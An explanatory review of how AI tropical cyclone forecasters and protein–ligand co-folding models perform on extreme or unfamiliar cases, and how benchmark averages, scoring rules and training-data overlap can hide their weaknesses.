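*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on the northern hemisphere's tropical cyclones from May to November 2023. It followed the scoring rules of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific.

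Large models usually finish too late for the next official forecast, so forecasters shift the previous run to match the storm's current position and strength. With this adjustment, GraphCast's track errors were 15% smaller than the best conventional model's at four days ahead and 28% smaller at five. But all four AI models had larger intensity errors than a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms.

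Without the adjustment, the AI models' intensity errors grew quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots (74 km/h) after three days. That is enough to forecast a Category 4 hurricane as a Category 1. The average bias was almost as large as the average error, so nearly every forecast was too low.

DeMaria and colleagues excluded from these averages three forecasts by the older FourCastNet, in which winds exceeded 500 knots, because any forecaster would have spotted the failure immediately. Excluding them is reasonable for a tool with a human in charge, but an automatic warning system would need its own check for such cases.

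To find out why the storms weakened, DeMaria and colleagues built an idealised storm with a peak wind of 53 knots and moved it 15 km, about as far as an AI model's track error grows in six hours. They then looked for the storm at the original position that had the smallest squared error against the moved one. Squared error penalises a sharp storm in the wrong place twice, for predicting strong winds where there are none and for missing them where they occur. The best match was therefore weaker and wider than the original. After 28 repetitions, or a week of six-hour steps, the peak wind had fallen to about the level in the AI forecasts.

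The real AI forecasts weakened faster than the idealised storm in the first 12 hours. DeMaria and colleagues think the blurred reanalysis data probably added to the effect of the double penalty. In the journal version of the study, they compared forecasts started from American data with those started from ECMWF data. The ECMWF data significantly improved the tracks but barely changed the intensity errors.

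The pattern persisted in newer models. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had lower track errors than NHC's official forecasts in 2025 but no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the Florida station's hurricane specialist. AIGFS, the AI version of the US weather agency's global model, has the same limitation. It is still attractive for tracks because the agency estimates it needs only 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version.

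### Learning from storm records

Google DeepMind addressed this weakness by training a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on observed storms as well as gridded weather. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* page, the public knew the model as FNV3 during the 2025 season, and NHC's adjusted version was called GDMI.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) takes its storm data from IBTrACS, an international archive of nearly 5,000 storms. Experts compile the records after each storm, estimating its position, peak wind, central pressure and how far winds of various strengths extended.

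A storm record is a short row of numbers, but the model works with maps, so the team turned each record into extra maps. One shows where a cyclone is, as a blob around its centre, and the others give the wind speed and other properties of a cyclone at that location. The team first trained the model on reanalysis data alone, then added the storm maps, and finally fine-tuned it on the starting states of HRES with the storm maps still included.

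During a forecast, the model predicts the weather and the storm maps together, six hours at a time. A tracking program follows the blob on the storm maps and reads the wind speed at its centre. The forecast can therefore give a peak wind of 140 knots even if no cell on the weather map has a wind nearly that strong.

Alet and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Training on storm records slightly improved tracks five to seven days ahead, but had a negligible effect on intensity when the team still derived it from the weather maps. Reading intensity from the storm maps gave consistent gains. So the improvement came mainly from giving the model a better quantity to predict, and the storm on the weather map probably stayed blurred. That may be why Chalumeau and colleagues still found that the related WeatherNext 2 underestimated peak winds in the 2025 cyclones.

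A Nature referee made a related point in the paper's *Peer Review File*. The predicted storm properties don't feed back into the weather forecast, so the referee saw this part of the model as a way to estimate fine detail from coarse data rather than a simulation of the storm's core. The distinction matters little to someone who needs a wind speed, but more to a researcher who wants to study how storms strengthen.

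WeatherNext Cyclones predicted the intensity of storms in 2023 and 2024 much more accurately than HWRF, a detailed physics-based hurricane model that the US weather agency has run for many years. At an average error of 15 knots, it could forecast about 40 hours further ahead than HWRF. HWRF had gained about 31 hours over the previous decade. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), sums up the gains in track, intensity and wind extent as an extra day of warning.

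WeatherNext Cyclones has one advantage in the comparison because its score is for the average of an ensemble, which cancels out some random errors, while HWRF makes a single forecast. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this and note that forecasters routinely use ensemble averages in the same way. They also mapped the errors storm by storm against HAFS, the successor to HWRF, and found a fair number of places where HAFS had the lower intensity error.

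By CRPS, WeatherNext Cyclones beat ENS on 99.2% of targets in 2023 and GenCast on 99.8%. But Alet and colleagues found that a version trained without any storm records was about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather. These win rates therefore don't reflect the effect of adding storm records, the change that mattered most to hurricane forecasters.

### Correcting a finished forecast

ECMWF and the University of Cambridge left the AI weather model as it was and corrected its output. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, describe a second, much smaller system that learns how far AIFS's intensity forecasts tend to be off:

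1. AIFS makes its usual forecast, and a tracking program finds the storm in it and notes its intensity.
2. The system cuts out the forecast wind, temperature, humidity and pressure patterns around the storm, and calculates 112 summary figures from the forecast and the storm's recent history.
3. Two kinds of model, one based on decision trees and the other a neural network that reads the maps, each estimate the error in AIFS's intensity.
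4. The system combines the estimates, with weights of 60% for the trees and 40% for the network, and adds the result to the AIFS forecast.

The training data cover 2016–2024, and cases of rapid intensification count double. Forecasters define rapid intensification as a rise in peak wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under the direction of one scientist, who set the goal and the test and checked the results. The agent's first solution was needlessly complicated, and simplifying it didn't make the forecasts worse.

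The team kept 2025 for testing. The table shows average errors over lead times from 12 hours to seven days.

| Peak wind in 2025, knots | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones | NHC official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all storms worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| Error, North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Error, rapid intensification in those two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
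| Bias, rapid intensification in those two basins | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

The correction cut the overall error by a factor of nearly three. The remaining gaps between AIFS-TC and its two rivals are not statistically significant. AIFS-TC's success also shows that the original forecast contained useful information about intensity, even though its wind speeds were useless at face value. Much of AIFS's problem was therefore calibration, in the sense used for records.

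The error for rapid intensification fell by more than two thirds, but for all three leading forecasts it is still about twice the usual size, and almost all of it is underprediction. Some of that underprediction is again due to the forecaster's dilemma, because the sample includes only cases where a storm did strengthen quickly and omits false alarms.

There were also few cases of rapid intensification, and the 95% confidence interval for AIFS-TC's error in them runs from 14.8 to 29.3 knots. ECMWF's own article, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), gives the corrected error as about 23 knots instead of 20.9 and doesn't explain the difference.

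Both solutions depend on records of strong storms, so they leave open how well an AI model would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. The FourCastNet experiment created that situation by withholding strong cyclones from training.

### The 2025 season: average errors

The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season was a demanding test. It had only five hurricanes, but three reached Category 5, the second-highest number on record. There were 23 episodes of rapid intensification, which accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared NHC's official forecasts with the models its forecasters had used that season, the first in which they used AI models in real time.

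| Average intensity error, Atlantic 2025, knots | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HAFS, version A | 7.2 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| HWRF | 8.2 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 25.9 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 9.2 | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
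| No-skill baseline | 8.4 | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

WeatherNext Cyclones was the best single model in the Atlantic for most of the forecast period and roughly tied with the official forecast. Local 10 reported that it beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times, but in NHC's final tables it did so at three of the eight lead times, by less than a knot each time, and tied at one more. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast had the lower error at all eight lead times.

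ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at predicting intensity. Weak storms are therefore a problem for global models whether or not they use AI. The fairest physics-based comparison is with specialised hurricane models such as HAFS.

NHC's forecasters see the models' output before they issue the official forecast, so it isn't independent of the models it is compared with. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored the Nature paper on WeatherNext Cyclones. But they applied NHC's standing rules, and not all of their results favour the model.

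A season's average error also depends on how difficult its storms were to forecast. The official forecast's 48-hour error averaged 13.7 knots across all Atlantic forecasts in 2025, up from 10.0 over the previous five years, but the no-skill baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots. NHC measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is below the baseline's, and on that measure the official forecast improved slightly, from 39% to 41%.

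### The 2025 season: rapid intensification

The ranking changes when the question is whether a forecast caught rapid intensification. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, compared forecasts for the Atlantic storms that went through it, using the critical success index:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster who caught 10 of 23 episodes and raised 5 false alarms would score 10 ÷ (23 + 5), or 0.36, out of a perfect score of 1. The index counts misses and false alarms equally.

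The official forecast caught a larger share of rapid intensification episodes than any model and had the highest index. WeatherNext Cyclones did about as well as HWRF, and their symbols overlap on NHC's chart. In contrast, on average error, WeatherNext Cyclones had beaten HWRF at every lead time, by 35% at 48 hours, and had nearly tied with the official forecast.

One likely reason is that NHC scored the average of the model's ensemble. Suppose every member starts at 60 knots and predicts a jump to 100, half of them on Monday and half on Tuesday. The average rises to 80 knots on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. Rapid intensification requires a rise of at least 30 knots in a day, so the average doesn't count as a forecast of it, even though every member predicted it.

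Scores for the full ensemble only partly fit this explanation. Mark DeMaria's analysis, reproduced by Local 10, covers probability forecasts for rapid intensification in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. WeatherNext Cyclones was the best model two to three days ahead, when members are likely to disagree most about timing, but it did poorly at short lead times. Google DeepMind also replaced the tracking program in late September, so results for the whole season mix two versions of the system. The old program averaged values around the storm's centre, and Alet and colleagues found that the new one noticeably improved intensity forecasts.

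The comparison of hits and false alarms also has a gap, because it covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. It would not count a false alarm for a storm that never did. Jerry, for example, did not strengthen as forecasters had predicted. Adding such storms could lower the index of any forecast that tends to predict strengthening too readily, including the official one.

News coverage was more enthusiastic. Freedman wrote in the CNN report *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that forecasters said Google DeepMind's model had allowed them to reach the "holy grail" of accurately predicting rapid changes in intensity. The best evidence is the forecast for Hurricane Melissa. NHC gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, when Melissa was only a Category 1 hurricane. Cangialosi and colleagues say that AI ensembles and better regional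 models gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive forecasts.

But the official forecast of Melissa's intensity beat every model at nearly every lead time. The CNN account and the verification could both be right if the AI model was a valuable input that worked best when forecasters combined it with other evidence. Nobody has measured how much it contributed, which would require comparing forecasters' predictions with and without it.

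### Storms that drop out of the comparison

Average errors can also mislead when a model makes no forecast for some storms. For their main comparisons of track and intensity, Alet and colleagues followed NHC's rule and scored a case only if every model in the comparison predicted that the cyclone would still exist. This ensures that all models are scored on the same cases. But if one model fails to predict that a difficult storm will still exist, the rule drops that case from every model's score, including its own.

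In the second round of review, a referee wrote that the rule favours "cautious" forecasting systems, those "with many misses but excellent forecasts for the few systems they predict". The referee asked for each forecasting system's hit rate alongside its errors.

The way the team calculated ensemble averages shows how this could happen. They calculated an average only if at least 30% of members still predicted the storm, and they included only those members. If 20 members out of 50 predict a storm of 80 knots and the other 30 predict that it will die out, the forecast counts as 80 knots. If only 10 members predict the storm, there is no average, and the case is left out of the comparison.

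The developers agreed that the rule could in principle favour overly cautious systems, but gave two reasons for not adding hit rates. First, they had also scored the models on all storms, without requiring the others to have made a forecast, using relative economic value. This measures how much a user would save by acting on a forecast, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, so a model that missed many storms would score lower. Second, weather services don't always run regional models such as HAFS for every storm, so a hit rate would count some storms as misses when the model had not been run.

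The first reason addresses much of the objection for tracks and for the probability of strong winds at a given place, where WeatherNext Cyclones did better than ENS in many comparisons. But the developers calculated the value at every possible probability threshold and reported the highest. Like the potential CRPS, this gives a model credit for a correction that users couldn't have known in advance. Separate checks help here because they showed that WeatherNext Cyclones' forecast probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS.

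The second reason is valid, but calculating hit rates only for forecasts that someone ran is a simple remedy. DeMaria and colleagues had already done something similar in 2024. They took cases in which every model had the storm at the start, then counted how often each model still had it later. Most of the AI models still had more than 90% of the storms after a week. Without a figure like this for WeatherNext Cyclones and HAFS, readers can't tell how much the missing cases affect the intensity comparison between them.

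Another referee's question led the developers to test strong storms more directly, by checking whether the model's advantage over HAFS depended on storm strength. The model's errors clearly grew with storm strength, but its advantage over HAFS showed no significant trend one, three or five days ahead. This is good evidence that the model's lead doesn't come only from weak storms. The developers' conclusion that the advantage is uniform "across the entire spectrum of storm intensities" is a little too strong, since a trend among the few strongest storms could easily go undetected. They left this analysis out of the paper to save space, so it appears only in the review file.

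### What 2026 could add

For the 2026 season, Google DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 members to as many as 1,000. A larger ensemble can represent rarer outcomes, such as rapid intensification that has a 1% chance of occurring, but it won't correct an error that all the members share. Local 10 noted in June that it wasn't yet clear where the extra members would help.

ECMWF has published one example of AIFS-TC from the season, a storm chosen by the system's developers. Maier-Gerber and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts for Hurricane Fausto in July closely follow the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stay too weak. NHC's verification of the whole season will be a better test, and should appear in spring 2027 if the centre keeps to its usual schedule.

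## Protein models: high averages and unfamiliar molecules

AI weather models do worst on extreme outcomes, while protein models have more trouble with unfamiliar inputs, such as a drug molecule that binds in a way the training data don't show. Their usual tests contain mostly familiar cases, so a protein model can have a high average and still fail on most of the unfamiliar ones. Several teams have measured a large gap in performance between the two kinds of cases. Only one system seems to have narrowed it much, and outsiders can't test that system.

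### How researchers score a predicted structure

A co-folding model takes a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule (a ligand), and predicts where the atoms of both will be when they bind. Most of these models refine random noise into a structure, much as GenCast does with weather, so each run gives a different result. Researchers usually generate 25 structures and keep the one with the highest confidence score from the model.

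To score a prediction, researchers line up the predicted binding site with the one found by experiment and calculate the RMSD between the predicted and actual positions of the ligand's atoms. A prediction usually counts as a success if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms. AlphaFold 3, the best-known co-folding model, succeeded on 80.5% of the PoseBusters V2 test set, and on 93.2% when told where the binding pocket was, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) puts the previous best result without the pocket at 38%, and puts AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program that fits a ligand into a known protein structure, at about 60% with the pocket.

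A cut-off turns each error into a pass or a fail, so a ligand 2.1 ångströms out counts the same as one on the wrong side of the protein. It also ignores errors in the protein, so a prediction can pass with the ligand in the right place but the pocket around it in the wrong shape, which would mislead a chemist trying to improve the molecule. Many researchers therefore also require a score above 0.8 on LDDT-PLI, which measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between ligand and protein atoms. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, found that 8.3% of predictions passed on RMSD but failed on LDDT-PLI.

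Neither measure shows whether a structure is physically possible, so a set of checks called PoseBusters tests for that. In 23.4% of the predictions, atoms of the ligand and the protein were too close together, and in 16%, part of the ligand was a mirror image of the molecule the model was given. Boltz-1x, a variant of the Boltz-1 model, fixes most of these faults by steering each prediction with simple physical rules, but it didn't place more ligands correctly. The share of successful predictions that passed the checks was also about the same for familiar and unfamiliar complexes (72% and 67%). Physical checks are worth running, but they wouldn't reveal that a model has trouble with unfamiliar molecules, because a ligand can be in a physically plausible position that is still wrong.

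### Why new structures are often near-copies

Developers usually train a co-folding model on structures that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, released before a certain date, and test it on later ones. This ensures the model hasn't seen the exact test structures. But laboratories tend to study one protein with many related molecules, so a structure released in 2022 may differ from one released in 2020 by a few atoms. The later structures that Škrinjar and colleagues collected included one group of 171 structures of the same coronavirus enzyme with different small molecules, and another of 136 complexes of protein kinases, a much-studied family of drug targets.

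A random split makes this problem worse because it scatters each series across the training and test sets. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, showed this for binding affinity, which is how strongly a ligand binds. They trained a simple model that was given only information about the protein. It can't have learned how a particular ligand fits a particular protein, yet under random splits its predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.64. When they kept whole protein families out of the training data, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33.

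Developers often remove test cases that resemble the training data, but the usual filters miss many of them. AlphaFold 3's developers used thresholds of 40% for protein sequence similarity and 85% for ligand chemical similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues show that two proteins below the protein threshold can still have the same shape, pocket and way of binding a ligand, and that two ligands below the ligand threshold can still bind in nearly the same position.

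### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that groups test cases by how much they resemble the training data. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released between October 2021 and January 2025, with 3,047 ligands to score. The team kept only good-quality X-ray structures and removed close duplicates.

They measured how similar each test complex was to each complex released before the cut-off by multiplying two numbers. The first is how far the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features when laid on top of each other. The second is the share of the test pocket's residues (the protein's building blocks) that have a counterpart in the other pocket. If the ligands overlap by 60% and half the pocket matches, the similarity is 30 out of 100. A test complex's score is its highest similarity to any training complex. It therefore counts as familiar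 only if the training data contain a similar ligand, in a similar position, in a similar pocket.

By this measure, 75% of the ligands in the benchmark and 87% of the complexes in the PoseBusters test set score above 50. AlphaFold 3's 80.5% therefore mainly measures performance on familiar ways of binding.

The team found that the success rates of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 all rose with similarity to the training data. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 on 90 ligands from the least similar group, which has scores of 20 or below. It placed 28.9% of them correctly, compared with 61.2% of the ligands in FoldBench, a more typical test set.

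Unfamiliar complexes aren't unusually hard from a physical point of view. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by giving a conventional docking program the protein in exactly the shape it has when the ligand is bound, and the program did about equally well at all levels of similarity. This works as a measure of difficulty, but it isn't a fair comparison with AlphaFold 3, since nobody knows that shape before the experiment.

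Another comparison gives more direct evidence of memorisation. The team copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex, fitted the new ligand to it and adjusted the result to remove clashes. For familiar complexes, this copying method came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate when RMSD was the only criterion. It did worse when LDDT-PLI also counted, and it depends on someone being able to pick the best template, so AlphaFold 3 is still the more useful tool.

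Even for unfamiliar complexes, the models usually found the right pocket and got its shape broadly right, but they got the ligand's position and orientation inside it wrong. The exceptions were mostly ligands that resemble very common molecules, such as nucleotides and amino acids. The models had seen these in many different proteins and placed them fairly well. This suggests that the errors come partly from a shortage of varied examples.

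*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* is more encouraging. It compared predictions with 557 new structures of ligands bound to a single viral enzyme, Mac1, and found that co-folding models could accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 92–94% of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, against 83% for a docking program. That criterion is looser than the usual one, because it requires only that the ligand's centre be within 2.5 ångströms of the right place, so a ligand turned back to front could pass. AlphaFold 3's and Chai-1's errors clustered around 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, with 1 the most common. All the ligands bind the same protein, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar pockets, but chemists spend much of their time doing this, trying new molecules on one protein.

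Poor placement may also matter less in practice than it seems. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, a later version of the study, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts proteins without ligands. Retrospective tests suggested that docking placed ligands less accurately in AlphaFold 2's structures than in experimental ones. But when researchers used each kind of structure to search for new ligands, they found similar numbers, of similar quality.

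### How the mix of cases moves the average

A model's average success rate depends on the shares of familiar and unfamiliar ligands in the test set, just as a weather model's average error depends on the share of record-breaking days. Suppose Model X places 85% of familiar ligands correctly and 25% of unfamiliar ones, while Model Y places 80% and 45% correctly.

| Invented example | Familiar ligands | Unfamiliar ligands | Test set with 10% unfamiliar | Test set with 50% unfamiliar |
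|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 25% | 79% | 55% |
| Model Y | 80% | 45% | 76.5% | 62.5% |

Model X's average falls from 79% on the first test set to 55% on the second, although the model hasn't changed. X does better than Y on the first set but worse on the second, so a company working on an unfamiliar target should choose Y.

The real shares are even more uneven. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a ready-to-use version of the benchmark, has 2,073 complexes, of which only 76 are in the least similar group. If a model doubled its success rate on those 76 from 25% to 50%, its overall average would rise by less than one percentage point.

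The mix also changes when developers add training data. Boltz-2's training data run to June 2023, almost two years later than Boltz-1's, and include more than 25,000 additional entries. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on structures released after that date, measuring similarity against each model's own training data. The extra data moved more test cases into the familiar groups, but Boltz-2 was not discernibly better at unfamiliar cases. A developer who reported only the average could present this as better generalisation, when the test had become easier for the new model.

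Even the cut-off date can be ambiguous, because laboratories often deposit a structure months before the archive releases it. *BioEmu2* (2026), which describes a model of how proteins move, excludes 584 complexes from the Runs N' Poses benchmark because they were deposited by the cut-off date but released after it. That is more than a fifth of the benchmark, so scores from the full and reduced versions may not be comparable.

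### Do the models follow physics?

A model that had learned why molecules bind should respond when the reasons disappear. Masters and colleagues tested this by changing binding sites so that the ligand ought to leave. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division and binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They identified the 11 residues that touch the ATP and changed them in three ways:

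- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with a residue of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all kept ATP in its usual position after the glycine change. With phenylalanine, some of the models moved it, but the predictions still favoured the old pocket, and several had overlapping atoms. After the third change, the ATP generally stayed in its original place. The models' training data had included CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on a structure that wasn't in the training data, the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the models again predicted nearly the same position every time, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom never predicted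 the correct one.

The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard docking test set. The ligand was in the right place in 78% of its high-confidence predictions before the changes, and still there in 42–52% afterwards, depending on the change.

These numbers need to be checked against what should have happened. Masters and colleagues did this for some of the cases by simulating the ligand's movement in and out of the pocket and estimating how much of the time it would stay bound.

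| Simulated case | Probability that the ligand is bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unchanged | 0.61 |
| All 11 residues changed to glycine | 0.42 |
| All 11 changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| All 11 changed to dissimilar residues | 0.00 |
| Glucose in its enzyme, unchanged | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group added | 0.81 |
| Glucose with two methyl groups added | 0.06 |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, because ATP would still be bound much of the time. The other two changes are much stronger evidence. In the glucose test, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first added methyl group, and Masters and colleagues say it responded as expected. But according to their own simulation, that molecule should usually stay bound, so Chai-1 moved it too early. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond.

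The models' inputs explain part of the failure. Most co-folding models receive a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins from other species, as well as the protein's sequence. Changing 11 residues barely affects which relatives a search finds, so the alignment still describes a protein that binds ATP. A co-folding model also can't report that a ligand doesn't bind. It has to place the molecule somewhere, although, as Masters and colleagues point out, that could be anywhere on the protein's surface. Their results don't fit a simple account of memorisation either, since AlphaFold 3 was no more likely to keep placing the ligand in the altered binding site for proteins with many training examples than for those with few.

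Later work found signs that protein models both learn physics and memorise known structures. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, studied the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce for a molecule, including very rare ones. A shape that the model generates once in a million attempts takes about a million runs to find by repetition. Hasyim's method instead alters part of the random noise behind an existing prediction, favours changes that lead towards rare shapes, and then corrects for that preference when estimating how common each shape is. For EF-Tu, a bacterial protein with parts that swing open and shut, Boltz-2 produced a half-open form far from anything in its training data. But across the examples, it produced shapes close to known crystal structures too often.

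This preference matters for proteins that have more than one correct shape. Some switch between two quite different folds, and a model that predicts only the better-known fold misses the other. Chakravarty, Porter and colleagues concluded that when AlphaFold did predict the alternative fold of such proteins, it relied on memorised structures. Smaller changes of shape can also cause errors. In one example from Runs N' Poses, a kinase was in an inactive form that some drugs target, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the other form and misplaced the ligand.

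### Binding strength in unfamiliar families

Chemists also want to know which of many molecules binds most strongly. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested two co-folding systems that predict this, Boltz-2 and Nesso-1. They measured each protein's familiarity by counting the public structures for its family up to 2019. Their data cover 18,759 complexes, but the two systems had usable predictions for only some of them.

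Nesso-1's correlation with measured binding strength was 0.45 higher for families with more than 300 structures than for families with one. A simple statistical model, trained without any members of the family it was tested on, showed no such increase. On families with five structures or fewer, the simple model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with Nesso-1's 0.32. It also had a higher correlation than Boltz-2, 0.51 to 0.31, but that comparison covered only 189 complexes, too few to rule out chance.

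The average over all families hides this reversal. Across the whole set, the co-folding correlation was 0.59. Under a random split, a predictor that always returns the average for the protein's family reached 0.56. A high correlation may therefore come mainly from predicting which families tend to bind strongly, which doesn't help in choosing between two molecules for the same protein. On one little-studied protein with 643 newly tested compounds, ranking them by molecular weight gave a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2.

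Developers don't always disclose their training data, so the number of structures in a family is a rough stand-in for what a model was trained on. Rarely studied families may also be harder for other reasons. When Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues looked at ligand positions instead of binding strength, a docking program that learns nothing from protein families succeeded on 86% of 50 well-studied targets but only 62% of 50 from families with a single structure. Docking showed no such drop in Runs N' Poses, perhaps because that benchmark defines familiarity by the ligand's position.

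One experiment suggests that part of the gap is fixable. Without an alignment of related proteins, Boltz-2 placed 66% of ligands correctly for the well-studied targets and 2% for the others. With an alignment, its success rate stayed at 66% for the well-studied targets but rose to 46% for the others. The model was the same in both runs, so much of the gap came from missing information about the protein. The alignment therefore deserves particular care when the target is unfamiliar.

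### Mutation scores and the variants engineers want

Protein engineers use other models to predict what happens when they change a protein's sequence. The standard test is ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory assays that each measure how well many variants of one protein work. For each assay, evaluators rank the variants by predicted and by measured performance and calculate how well the two rankings agree. A model's headline score is its average agreement across assays.

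The rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. The score is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The formula weights every variant equally, but an engineer cares mostly about the few at the top.

Suppose an assay has 1,000 variants and a model ranks 990 of them in the right order but puts the ten best in the middle of the list. The rank correlation is still 0.985. If the model puts the ten best at the bottom, the correlation is 0.94. In either case, a laboratory that made the model's top 100 variants would find none of the ten best. Both correlations are far higher than real models achieve. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) cites an evaluation of nine models on ProteinGym in which the best ordinary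 correlations were between 0.4 and 0.5.

Averaging over assays can also hide weak results on proteins with few known relatives. Many of these models judge a mutation by whether related proteins have it. If a position is the same in thousands of species, changing it is probably harmful, but if only five relatives are known, the lack of variation is weak evidence of harm. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.5 on 180 well-covered proteins and 0.1 on 20 others. Its average is 0.46, and someone working on one of the 20 couldn't tell from that figure that the model does poorly on their protein.

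An average can also hide failures on variants with several mutations. Two mutations that are harmless alone can wreck a protein together. A model that only adds up the effects of single mutations will miss this, but if nine in ten variants in an assay have only one mutation, its score will barely drop. ProteinGym's leaderboard therefore also breaks results down by the number of known relatives and the number of mutations, and includes measures that focus on the best variants. These figures are more useful to an engineer than the average.

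### Which predictions to trust

The models' confidence scores are only a weak warning of poor results on unfamiliar molecules, which makes those results more harmful. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined seven co-folding models on Runs N' Poses, with 25 predictions for each complex. Choosing the prediction with the highest confidence gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. In about three quarters of cases, the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

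Knowing whether the whole set of predictions is any good is more useful. Broster and colleagues found that agreement among the predictions indicates this better than confidence does, much as a narrow spread in a weather ensemble suggests a more certain forecast. Their measure takes each prediction's distance to its three closest neighbours, counts anything over 2 ångströms as 2, and compares the average with 2 ångströms. The score is 0.9 if the neighbours are typically 0.2 ångströms away, and 0 if no two predictions are within 2 ångströms of each other.

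The team compared the two signals by calculating how often a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 87% for agreement and 76% for the models' confidence. Agreement also did better than measures of similarity to the training data, including the one from Runs N' Poses, which nobody can calculate for a new complex because it requires the ligand's true position.

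But a model can be consistently wrong. If it has memorised one position for a pocket, all 25 predictions may agree on that position even for a ligand that binds differently. The altered binding sites would be a good test of whether agreement is a reliable signal, since it should then fall when the pocket no longer fits the ligand.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap is still wide for publicly available models. In September 2026, Jang and colleagues included two newer models, Protenix-v1 and ESMFold2, in their tests. They also tried SoupFold, which combines the internal representations of four co-folding models and uses one of those models to produce the final structure.

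| Ligands placed correctly | FoldBench (526 ligands) | Least similar group of Runs N' Poses (90 ligands) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| SoupFold with Protenix-v1 | 66.0% | 25.6% |
| SoupFold with ESMFold2 | 67.7% | 28.9% |

Both newer models beat AlphaFold 3 on the typical test set but not on the least familiar ligands. The last column covers only 90 ligands, of which AlphaFold 3 placed 26 correctly, ESMFold2 25 and Protenix-v1 19, so the differences between models there are uncertain. However, every model does worse in the second column than in the first, and the drop is far too large to be chance.

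In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters looked at the developers' own results for two other recent systems, Pearl and a preview version of OpenFold3. Both did well on several benchmarks but had similar trouble with complexes unlike their training data.

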